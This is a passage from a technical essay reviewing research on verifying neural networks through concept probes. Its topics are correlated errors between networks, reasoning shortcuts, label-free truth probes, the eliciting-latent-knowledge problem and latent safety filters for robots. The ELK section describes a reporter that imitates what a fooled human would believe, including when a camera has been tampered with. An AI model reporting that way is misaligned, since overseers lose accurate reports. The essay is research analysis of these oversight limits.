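In each of these designs, the proof relates the outputs of two learned functions, one of which is a probe or detector that nobody has verified against the world. Verifying that detector against a third network would leave the third network unverified in the same way. Eventually one of the networks has to be checked against something other than another network, which in practice means labelled cases.

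The proof does carry evidence from those cases. Suppose that "if g outputs yes, f brakes" holds throughout a region, and that a scene in the region has a stop sign at which f does not brake. Then g cannot have output "yes", because the property would be false. Every stop sign that f misses is therefore one that g misses too. Inside the region,

P(stop sign and f does not brake) ≤ P(stop sign and g outputs no).

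If tests on labelled scenes bound the right-hand side, the same bound applies to f, whether or not the two networks err independently.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) reached this bound with a probe in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They studied a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and computes where the car should go next. They trained the probe, a small classifier on the network's late layers, to detect a road bending strongly to the right, then tried to prove that the network never steers left when the probe outputs "yes". Their main argument assumed what they call "perfect generalization", that the probe is right for every possible input, which is the full semantic claim. They then dropped this assumption and defined γ as the probability that the road bends right and the probe misses it, so the guarantee holds with probability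 1 − γ.

This figure can make the system look better than it is. If a fifth of all scenes show a right-hand bend and the probe misses one in twenty of those bends, γ is 1 per cent and the guarantee covers 99 per cent of all scenes, but only 95 per cent of the right-hand bends that the rule is about.

Cheng and colleagues proved that, within a region built from recordings of one stretch of German motorway, the network never suggests steering far left when the probe detects a right-hand bend. A monitor detects latents outside that region. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight under the same conditions. For other vehicles in adjacent lanes, the probe did little better than chance, possibly because late layers discard information that isn't needed for steering. Properties involving a concept can't be verified without a working probe for it.

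A developer with labelled scenes could test f on them directly, so a reference is useful mainly when it is reused. A regulator could test one stop-sign detector on a very large private collection, and each manufacturer could then verify its own network against that detector after every update, without new labels. This works for Xie and colleagues' design because g has its own input and does not change when f does. It works less well for a probe or concept map that reads f's latents, because developers who retrain the encoder have to fit the probe or the affine map again, and the old test results no longer apply. A separate detector also makes verification harder, since the verifier must handle both networks from the pixels up, which is why the experiments used such tiny ones.

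### When two networks are wrong together

If nobody has tested the reference thoroughly, agreement can still be evidence, but only to the extent that the two functions make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two classifiers accept false claims, and let ρ be the correlation between those errors. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is

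p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two classifiers are wrong on 10 and 5 per cent of false claims, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5 per cent. If the weaker classifier also makes every error the better one makes, both are wrong on 5 per cent, ten times as many, with no change in either classifier's accuracy.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for 15 language models judging whether statements were true. It averaged 0.25 for the models' written answers and 0.28 for linear probes on their activations. At 0.28, the two classifiers in the example would accept the same false claim about 2.3 per cent of the time. The probes shared fewer errors than the written answers, 9.1 per cent of false claims compared with 13.3, but only because they were more accurate. Pairing probes from different model families lowered one measure of correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but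 shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, shared errors rose slightly.

This casts some doubt on Xie and colleagues' hope that a different architecture will prevent systematic errors. It is weaker evidence about the effect of different training data, because model families may learn from much the same text.

Hu and colleagues' figures allow a similar estimate for ResNet18 and CLIP. ResNet18 misclassified 163 of about 5,000 test photographs. CLIP, looking at the photographs directly, classified 145 of these correctly, or nearly nine-tenths, and 18 wrongly. CLIP's overall error rate was 1.21 per cent, so if its errors were independent of ResNet18's, it would have misclassified only about two of the 163. The two networks shared about nine times as many errors as that. Some of the shared errors may be on photographs that are ambiguous or mislabelled.

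Much of that advantage disappears when CLIP's concepts are read from ResNet18's latents, as they are in the verified properties. CLIP classified 145 photographs correctly by itself, but only 84 of those through the affine map. In one example from Mangal and colleagues, CLIP by itself correctly classified a photograph of a plane, but ResNet18 and CLIP through the map both classified it as a ship.

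This matters for the truck property, because its proof would limit false alarms. If ResNet18 never outputs "truck" without "wheels > ears", it can classify a cat as a truck only when "wheels > ears" also holds for that image under the concept map. Hu and colleagues produced errors of this kind, in which both the network and the concept map were wrong. They altered photographs by at most 8/255 per pixel, too little to notice, until ResNet18 misclassified all of them. Among the images it then classified as trucks, most of the truck predicates held, although the photographs showed other things.

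Shared training data can have the same effect without any attacker. If most captioned photographs with the word "wheels" show whole vehicles on roads, CLIP's direction for wheels may partly respond to roads, and a truck classifier trained on similar photographs may respond to them too. The probes for "horse" that relied on background scenery had this weakness. A proof that two classifiers with this weakness agree would only confirm that they use the same cue.

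Mangal and colleagues expect concept maps to improve as developers train larger vision-language models on more data. The maps will probably become more accurate, but Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after correcting for the chance agreement expected from high accuracy. If vision models follow the same trend, a larger reference model will make fewer errors, but the network under test will share a larger proportion of those that remain. Agreement between the two would then reveal less about those cases.

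### Properties stated in plain language

Recent systems let a user write the whole property in ordinary words. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a user might ask whether a bird is still classified correctly when its beak is hidden. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the action ("occlude"). The object detector Grounding DINO then draws a box around the beak in a given photograph, and a standard verifier checks whether any permitted change to the pixels in that box alters the classification.

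The verifier receives only pixel coordinates, not the word "beak", so the detector determines what the word refers to. In tests on photographs of birds, the language models identified objects and actions correctly in 85 to 98 per cent of requests, but the detector's best single setting located the right object only 55 per cent of the time. With that setting and no further check, nearly half the proofs would be about the wrong part of the picture. In 83 per cent of cases at least one setting succeeded, but someone has to know which one.

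Elboher and colleagues include such a check. The user sees the box and can reject it, in which case the system returns "unknown". This takes little effort and is quite effective at ending the chain of learned definitions, because a person confirms what the word means on the image in question. It is possible because the property concerns one photograph at a time, so the user doesn't have to approve a box for every bird that a classifier will ever see, which nobody could do.

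*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) describes a check on radiology reports written by a vision-language model. A solver tests whether the diagnoses in a report follow from its findings. The terms get their meaning from written rules based on clinical guidelines. A language model turns the guidelines into logic, and clinicians then correct the result. The method deliberately doesn't check whether the findings match the image, so a report that describes a shadow that isn't there can pass as long as its diagnoses follow from its findings.

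*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), draws a similar boundary for vehicles and robots. Its co-authors include Neider, who helped to propose specification networks. The agenda calls for large pretrained models to act as constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles, with independent checks wherever correctness can be stated formally. They concede that grounding, the link between observations and concepts, is often incomplete in open environments. They therefore want a perception component that outputs "pedestrian" to supply its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable, and to output "unknown" when those conditions fail.

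In their position paper *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) return to probes trained on labelled examples. They argue that captions are too imprecise to distinguish visually similar concepts such as a circle and an octagon, and that training separate networks, as Xie and colleagues do, takes extra effort and detaches the concepts from what the tested network has learned. They propose attaching a linear probe for each concept to the layer that represents it best, then searching for small image changes that break a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". When the search succeeds, the error may be in the octagon probe or in the stop-sign output, and a person has to look at the altered image to find out which.

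## Logical constraints satisfied by concepts with the wrong meaning

A rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign" relates three concepts, and a developer could prove dozens of such rules about one set of probes. A single proved rule doesn't determine what each probe means, but a probe with the wrong meaning might break another rule that mentions it. With enough proved rules, perhaps only probes with the intended meanings could satisfy them all, and logic alone would then determine what the probes mean.

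The best evidence on this proposal comes from neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network detects concepts in an input and a fixed logical rule derives the answer from them. Developers usually train these systems on correct final answers, without concept labels, and rely on the rule to make the network learn the intended concepts.

### Two probes that trade places

Suppose a car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian ahead or the traffic light is red. It has a "pedestrian" probe and a "red light" probe, and a verifier proves that the car stops whenever at least one of them outputs 1 and drives on otherwise. Now suppose that the "pedestrian" probe detects red lights and the "red light" probe detects pedestrians. If there is a pedestrian or a red light, at least one probe outputs 1 and the car stops. Otherwise both output 0 and the car drives on. The proven rule still holds on every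 input. The car even behaves correctly, because "A or B" means the same as "B or A".

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call it a reasoning shortcut when a system gets the right answers from concepts with unintended meanings. In their version of the example, the "red light" concept responds to pedestrians as well as to red lights. The shortcut becomes harmful when someone reuses the concepts. An autonomous ambulance might have an extra rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency if nobody is in the road. If the two probes are swapped, the "pedestrian" probe outputs 0 when a pedestrian crosses under a green light, so the rule lets the ambulance drive on. A verifier could prove that the ambulance obeys this rule too.

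In their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) list verification among the uses that shortcuts undermine. They explain that the problem is easy to miss because the author of an ordinary logic program decides what each symbol means, so people expect names and meanings to match. In a neuro-symbolic system, however, training determines what each symbol responds to.

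### Eight readings of four digits

Arithmetic constrains meanings more tightly than "or" does. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a small example. A classifier sorts images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 into four groups and gives each group a different label from 0 to 3, without being told which label belongs to which group. The only requirements are that the labels for an image of 0 and an image of 3 sum to 3, and that the labels for an image of 1 and an image of 2 also sum to 3.

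The only pairs of labels that sum to 3 are 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. Either pair can go to either rule, and each can go in either order, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments. The last column of the table tests a further rule, that the labels for two images of 1 and one image of 3 must sum to 5.

| Label for 0 | Label for 1 | Label for 2 | Label for 3 | Sum for 0 and 3 | Sum for 1 and 2 | Sum for 1, 1 and 3 |
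|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the intended assignment satisfies all three relations, so the proposal works here, even though none of the relations states what any single image shows. But the choice of rule matters, because adding any one correct sum of two digits instead, such as 1 + 3 = 4, would leave at least two possible assignments.

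The success also depends on assuming that the four groups get four different labels. Without that assumption, 16 assignments satisfy the first two rules, and two of those also satisfy the third. In the wrong one, images of 0 and 1 both get the label 2, and images of 2 and 3 both get the label 1.

Takemura and colleagues describe shortcuts as symmetries of a constraint problem, meaning ways of rearranging the labels that leave every rule satisfied. Swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" is a symmetry of the stopping rule. They prove that if a set of rules allows only the intended assignment, no swap of two labels can turn it into another valid one. Checking every pair of labels is not enough to show that the intended assignment is the only valid one, as their counterexample demonstrates. Its rules require three labels to follow one another in a cycle, much as a traffic light goes from red to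 green to amber and back to red. Swapping two labels breaks the order, but moving every label one step along preserves it, so three assignments are valid and the rules cannot determine which phase is red.

### Counting the meanings that a rule allows

Marconato and colleagues' 2023 paper gives a general way to count shortcuts. Let g be the true values of all the concepts in a situation, let α(g) be the values that the system detects, and let β be the rule that turns concept values into an answer. A system whose concepts follow α gives the right answer throughout the training data exactly when

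β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in the data.

The number of functions α that satisfy this condition is the number of meanings that the rule and the data allow. One is the intended meaning, and the others are shortcuts. The theorem assumes that the true concepts can be recovered from the input and that each combination of concepts has one right answer. It counts only systems whose outputs depend on the true concepts alone, so differences such as handwriting style have no effect.

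The stopping rule covers four combinations of pedestrian and red light. An empty street with a green light must map to itself, because no other combination leads to "go". Each of the other three can map to any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". That allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 functions, of which 26 are shortcuts, even if the training data contain every kind of scene.

The problem is worse with parity. If the answer is whether an odd number of three yes-or-no concepts are true, each of the eight combinations can map to any of the four with the same parity, which allows 4⁸ = 65,536 functions. Complete data again don't reduce this number.

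These counts favor the proposal because they assume that someone has supplied the right answer for every training input. A verifier that checks a relation between probes and a network's own output has no such answers to check against. For example, if both probes always output 0 and the car never stops, the stopping rule still holds on every input.

A rule can also hold because its condition is never met, as when a stop-sign detector never outputs "yes". *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a digit classifier that gets no labelled examples of a 6, only the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. A classifier can satisfy this rule by never outputting "9" for an image turned upside down.

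### Which remedies work

Besides the rule, the number of shortcuts depends on the training data, the training objective and which functions the network can learn. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tried to change each of these. They used three existing neuro-symbolic methods, DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, and trained 30 near-optimal models with each.

On the parity task, all the models learned a shortcut. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, with every pair of digits in the training data, between 83 and 100 per cent of the models did. When the researchers restricted the networks so that each concept depended only on its own part of the input, no model learned a shortcut on either task. For addition, this is because a single network now labels each image separately, so it must give two images of the same digit the same label. Since the labels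 for two images of a 4 must sum to 8, each label must be 4.

This remedy suits digits in separate images, but a pedestrian and a traffic light usually appear in the same image. Showing that a probe depends only on the pedestrian is a large part of showing that it means "pedestrian".

It also fails when the data are incomplete. In another task, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, and each pair was either all even or all odd. An even pair and an odd pair can have the same sum (4 + 8 = 5 + 7), so a network could swap even and odd digits and still get every training sum right. The table gives concept F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms, on a scale from 0 to 100. All of these networks already labelled each image separately.

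| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstructing the image | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Spreading predictions over all digits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Direct labels for some concepts | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Direct labels and spreading | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the same networks scored between 85 and 99 on the sums, although their concept scores were almost zero. No single remedy was enough. Direct labels worked well for two of the three methods, but only when combined with a penalty that pushed the network to use all ten digits.

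Extra rules were more effective in an experiment with three pairs of digits. Networks trained on sums alone had concept scores of about 0, networks trained on products alone scored between 38 and 78, and networks trained on both scored at least 98. The sum and product of two numbers determine the numbers except for their order, so the second rule excludes most of the wrong meanings that satisfy the first.

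Driving rules have much less structure than arithmetic. On BDD-OIA, a collection of driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts. Adding direct concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. The labels did not help with left turns, because annotators had marked the relevant concepts as absent in many scenes that contained them.

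Takemura and colleagues counted the remaining assignments on eight benchmarks, using a solver that lists them. For two of the four digit tasks, the rules left one assignment once each label had to have a different meaning. For BDD-OIA, the solver reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. The researchers had reduced this driving task to a few artificial examples, so the full data might allow fewer. Their repair method then fixed one concept's meaning at a time until no shortcut remained. The digit tasks needed one or two concepts fixed, but BDD-OIA needed all 21.

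They also prove that deciding whether a set of rules leaves only one assignment is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. In practice the solver took about half a second even with 21 concepts, and obtaining the information that the rules lack is harder than running this check.

### A truth probe trained on consistency

Truth seems a better candidate for this approach than pedestrians, because logic is largely a theory of how true statements relate to one another. The approach would also be especially useful for truth, since people may be unable to label statements about subjects they don't understand. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe for truth this way, without labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

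They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A language model computed a latent for each. The researchers subtracted the average latent of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" latent, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply detect the final word. A linear probe followed by a sigmoid then gave each text a probability of being true. Writing p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, training minimised the average over all questions of

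[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term penalises the probe for giving both texts a probability of 0.5. The probe answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

Across five models and ten datasets, this method, called contrast-consistent search, was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. A probe trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent across the datasets, which is some evidence that it found more than a peculiarity of the reviews. When the researchers put absurd answers in front of the questions, one model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's stayed above 82 per cent. They caution that correct answers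 in the same place had a similar effect, so the odd format, rather than the falsehoods, may have lowered the model's accuracy.

Exchanging "true" and "false" throughout still satisfies the consistency rule, because every statement remains opposite to its negation. Training therefore can't determine which side of the decision boundary means "true". For their reported results, Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose the more accurate of the two assignments. They also point out that conjunctions could identify the sides without labels. If the probe gives two statements opposite answers, one of them must be false, so their conjunction is also false, and the probe's answer to the conjunction is the one that means "false".

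### Any yes-or-no feature is consistent

The training objective has symmetries besides exchanging "true" and "false". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every possible way of answering the questions fits the objective equally well.

Let h be any function that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for example 1 if the question contains an even number of letters. Define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The theorem states that this probe achieves the lowest possible loss and that its answers are exactly h. The proof substitutes these values into the loss:

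- The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0.
- The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h.

The even-letter probe has a loss of zero, the minimum for a loss of this form, so it does as well on the loss as a perfect truth probe. For 1,000 questions, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions reach this minimum.

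A second theorem covers probes with intermediate probabilities. Take any trained probe and any function g. On each question where the probe's answer differs from g, replace both of its probabilities by one minus their value. The new probe answers according to g and has the same loss. For example, if p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the probe answers "yes" and its consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. After the replacement, p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.8, so the probe answers "no", but the term is (0.1 − 0.2)², which is again 0.01. (This theorem uses a corrected confidence term that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.)

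The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions. They don't show that a linear probe can compute these functions from a model's latents, and for a large set of questions it can't compute most of them. They also don't show which one training will find. Burns and colleagues' method could therefore still find truth in practice, but that would have to be because of how a particular model arranges its latents, not because of the logic of negation.

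Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding other prominent features to the text. In one experiment with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that the probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative. The label-free methods sorted the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, on the altered ones. Many of the 50 consistency-trained probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

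In a more realistic version, the text said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion. In a third experiment, earlier examples in the prompt showed that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half the consistency-trained probes answered as Alice would about companies and correctly about everything else. Other label-free methods were less affected in that experiment, and most of these distractions had less effect on a model tuned to follow instructions.

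Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that even the description "Alice's opinion" goes beyond the evidence. The probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one attributed to Alice.

### Adding more logic

A stricter test could require a probe to be consistent under conjunction, disjunction and implication as well as negation, and a verifier might prove that it is. This reduces the number of candidates, since the even-letter probe would soon give inconsistent outputs on combined statements.

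Requiring logical consistency still leaves many possible ways to label statements true or false. If we label 20 logically independent statements, such as "cats are mammals" and "Oslo is in Norway", by tossing a coin for each, and then work out every negation, conjunction and disjunction by the usual rules, the result never violates logic. There are 2²⁰ such results, over a million, because logic determines the truth of combined statements only once the truth of their parts is given.

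Most of those assignments don't correspond to anything a model would represent. Farquhar and colleagues expect the dangerous candidates to be the beliefs of particular people or groups, which are roughly consistent and which a language model needs to represent to predict what those people write. They disagree with Burns's suggestion that such truth-like features will be few enough to list and examine, because text on the internet reflects the beliefs of many cultures, political groups and famous individuals.

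Later tests support their pessimism about existing methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. They asked Llama 3.1 8B about one or the other and applied a range of methods, including consistency-trained probes. Most methods found political leaning even when the question was about accuracy, because leaning was the more prominent feature. The methods also performed worse when nearly all the training examples were true, or when some questions had no factual answer.

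Two remedies helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. The first combined several label-free predictors, in the hope that at least one tracked truth. The second added labelled examples from an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. It was probably unreliable because number comparisons have no political leaning, so labels for them can't train a probe to ignore political leaning.

For comparison, Farquhar and colleagues trained probes with correct labels on the task itself. These probes worked well in all their experiments, including those with distracting text. The labels distinguished truth from Alice's opinion because the two differed in about half the examples.

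### What is so and what a labeller would believe

Labels also have a limit, which *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates with an imaginary security system. An AI controls a vault that holds a diamond. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The AI must represent the tampering somewhere, since it predicts the resulting video correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore want to train a "reporter", an added part of the network that reads the AI's internal state, as a probe does, and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

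People label the simple cases, in which they can tell what happened. Two very different reporters fit those labels:

- The direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and reports that.

Let c(s) be 1 if the diamond is there in situation s, and let m(s) be 1 if a labeller who watched the video would believe that it is. The training labels are m(s), because labellers can only write down what they believe. If every label is right, m(s) = c(s) for every labelled situation, so a reporter that computes c and one that computes m give the same answers in those situations and have the same loss. They differ only where a labeller would be fooled, and the training set contains no such cases. Held-out cases labelled in the same way can't distinguish the reporters either.

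Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. If 50 of 10,000 labels are wrong because the video misled people, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores 100 per cent, while the direct translator scores 99.5 per cent. Choosing the more accurate reporter therefore means choosing the human simulator, which will fail when the camera has been tampered with.

Logical constraints don't distinguish m from c. A careful labeller's beliefs are consistent, so m satisfies the rules for negation and conjunction just as c does, along with everyday rules such as "if the thief has the diamond, it is not on the pedestal". Even if we proved that a reporter obeys all these rules in every situation, it could still be the human simulator.

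A human simulator can also satisfy other general requirements on the reporter's answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews outside researchers' proposals, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can meet that requirement by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video, then reporting on that world regardless of what really happened.

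More recently, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using differences between labellers. A language model is trained on answers judged under oversight of varying quality, with the quality stated each time, and is then asked at deployment to answer for an ideal evaluator. The training data then at least includes some cases where better-informed and worse-informed judges disagree. But no label comes from an ideal evaluator, so the method relies on the model generalizing correctly beyond the best judge in its training data.

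How much this matters depends on the concept. Labellers who see only the camera image will mark a street as empty when a person is standing behind a parked van. Developers can catch such errors with an observer on the pavement or a second sensor, and a well-informed observer is almost always right about pedestrians. For facts that no available observer can check, Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to build richer training sets and argue that none solves the problem in the worst case.

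### Labels that separate the remaining meanings

Constraints can still reduce the number of labels a developer needs and help the developer choose which to get. Takemura and colleagues prove that if k + 1 assignments remain and each label can have r values, identifying the right assignment takes at least log(k + 1)/log r labels, rounded up. In the digit example, with eight assignments and four values, the minimum is two labels. Learning that images of 0 have the label 0 leaves two assignments, and then learning that images of 1 have the label 1 leaves one. In the worst case, a developer needs a label for every concept on which the remaining assignments disagree.

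For the stopping rule, if the only alternative is that the two probes have been swapped, the developers can tell which is which from a single labeled scene with a pedestrian and a green light. To distinguish among all 27 possibilities, they need three labeled scenes: one with only a pedestrian, one with only a red light and one with both. The rule already covers the fourth scene, an empty street with a green light, so the developers don't need to label it.

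Even these small numbers depend on two assumptions that the rules don't guarantee. The first is that the list of possible meanings is complete. Every count in this case allows for a probe that confuses the named concepts with one another, but not for one that detects something outside the list, such as the brake lights of the car in front. The second is that a probe gives the same answer for all scenes with the same combination of concepts, so its answer for one pedestrian under a green light also holds for children, cyclists pushing bicycles and people in the rain. Without the second assumption, three labels establish the probe's answers for only three scenes, and the developers need many scenes of each kind to estimate how often the probe is wrong.

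Most of the scenes they collect should be ones where the remaining meanings disagree. Thousands of pictures of people waiting at red lights would do little to tell the two probes apart, because both should output 1 even if their meanings are swapped. The informative cases are pedestrians crossing under a green light and red lights over empty crossings.

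## A latent safety certificate that holds while the physical system fails

A labelled scene can separate two possible meanings of a probe only if the encoder gives the two kinds of scene different latents. If an empty street and a street with a pedestrian produce the same latent, the probe will give the same answer for both, whatever w and b are, and will be wrong about one of them. Roboticists have studied this problem most precisely, because they want to prove that a machine controlled through latents stays safe, and they can often compare the proof with equations for the machine itself.

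### Filtering a robot's actions

A robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but "spilled", like "pedestrian", is easy to recognise but very hard to define. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) proposed the latent safety filter for such cases in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. The filter uses a learned world model, in which an encoder turns camera images into a latent z and a second network predicts the next latent for any action the robot might take.

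The researchers train a probe, the failure classifier ℓ(z), on images that people have labelled safe or failed. The failure set contains all latents for which ℓ(z) is negative.

Staying outside that set at this moment isn't enough, because a robot that has just yanked the bag upwards will spill the sweets whatever it does next. The filter therefore computes a value for each latent:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), the highest V(z′) that any action can reach},

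where z′ is the latent that the world model predicts after the action. V(z) is the lowest classifier score on the path ahead if the robot always takes the safest action. Suppose the current latent has a score of 2, and the robot can choose between an action that leads to a latent with value −1 and one that leads to a latent with value 0.5. Then V(z) is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, which the researchers used on their robot, the filter allows the second action but blocks the first and hands control to a fallback controller trained to keep V high.

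The method worked fairly well on a real arm. The researchers deliberately trained one controller on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so its training data contained no spills. The controller spilled sweets in about 73 per cent of 15 runs without the filter and in about 26 per cent with it, and three of the four remaining spills lost a single sweet. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of two kinds of M&M's.

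Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfectly computed value function would only assure that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". They also note that their implementation has no formal assurances, since the world model, the classifier and the value function may all contain errors.

### Barriers in the physical and latent spaces

Control engineers have a standard kind of proof for keeping a system out of trouble. They choose a set of safe states and show that the system never leaves it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the usual tool, a function h of the state that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. It is a control barrier function if, from every state in the set, some control action satisfies

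rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. If α is 2, for example, h may fall by at most 1 per second when it equals 0.5, and by at most 0.2 per second when it equals 0.1. At the edge of the set, where h is zero, it may not fall at all. A controller that always respects this limit can't take the system out of the set.

A latent safety filter can use a barrier φ(z) that depends only on the latent, which makes the shape of the probe important. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) prove that the Lipschitz constant of the value function grows in proportion to that of the failure classifier, so a steep classifier gives a value function unsuitable as a barrier. Their smoother version doubled the rate at which a robot completed its task, compared with filters that switch abruptly to a fallback. A low Lipschitz constant is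 therefore useful here, but it is not evidence of what the probe detects.

Any proof about φ is also a proof about the latent model, an approximation engineers introduced to make the mathematics manageable. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* that such a guarantee "by itself is not immediately useful", because the physical system is the one that has to be safe. They define the model error γ as the largest difference between how the latent moves and how the latent model predicts it will. A barrier carries over to the physical system with a margin that depends on γ, provided that no unsafe state produces a latent in the certified region.

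Checking that proviso requires knowing every physical state that shares a given latent. This set of states is the latent's fiber.

### An exact model with a hidden variable

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show what can go wrong with a system of only two variables. The encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂, so the latent is z = x₁. One could think of x₁ as the position of a sealed vessel, which a camera can see, and x₂ as the heat inside it. True safety depends on both:

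h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂, with ℓ greater than 0 (here a fixed number, unlike the classifier above).

The system is safe as long as h is zero or more. The controller chooses u, which moves x₁ directly, while x₂ follows its own equation:

- rate of change of x₁ = u
- rate of change of x₂ = bx₁ − ax₂

The latent model "z changes at the rate u" is exact, so γ is zero. The function φ(z) = 1 − z is a valid control barrier function for it, since the controller can always choose a u that keeps z at or below 1. A verifier could prove all this without approximation.

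If a is negative, however, x₂ grows faster the larger it gets. The table compares two runs with a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5 in which the controller leaves x₁ at 0. In the first run x₂ starts at 0, and in the second it starts at 0.1.

| Time | Latent z | Control u | Model error | Barrier 1 − z | True safety if x₂ starts at 0 | True safety if x₂ starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
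| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.73 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −19.17 |

In the run where x₂ starts at 0.1, the physical system becomes unsafe at about time 3, but the certificate for the latent system remains true throughout.

A different barrier wouldn't help. To be trustworthy, a latent function must never exceed the true safety of any state that the system can reach. It has only one value for each fiber, so that value can be no higher than the lowest true safety on the fiber. Here the fiber of z = 0 includes states with arbitrarily large x₂, and h has no lowest value on it, so no number is low enough. Mootz and colleagues therefore conclude that no trustworthy latent function exists for this system. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Lutkus and colleagues, because the theorem's condition isn't met. Every fiber contains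 an unsafe state, so there are no latents to certify.

### Why a monitor sees nothing

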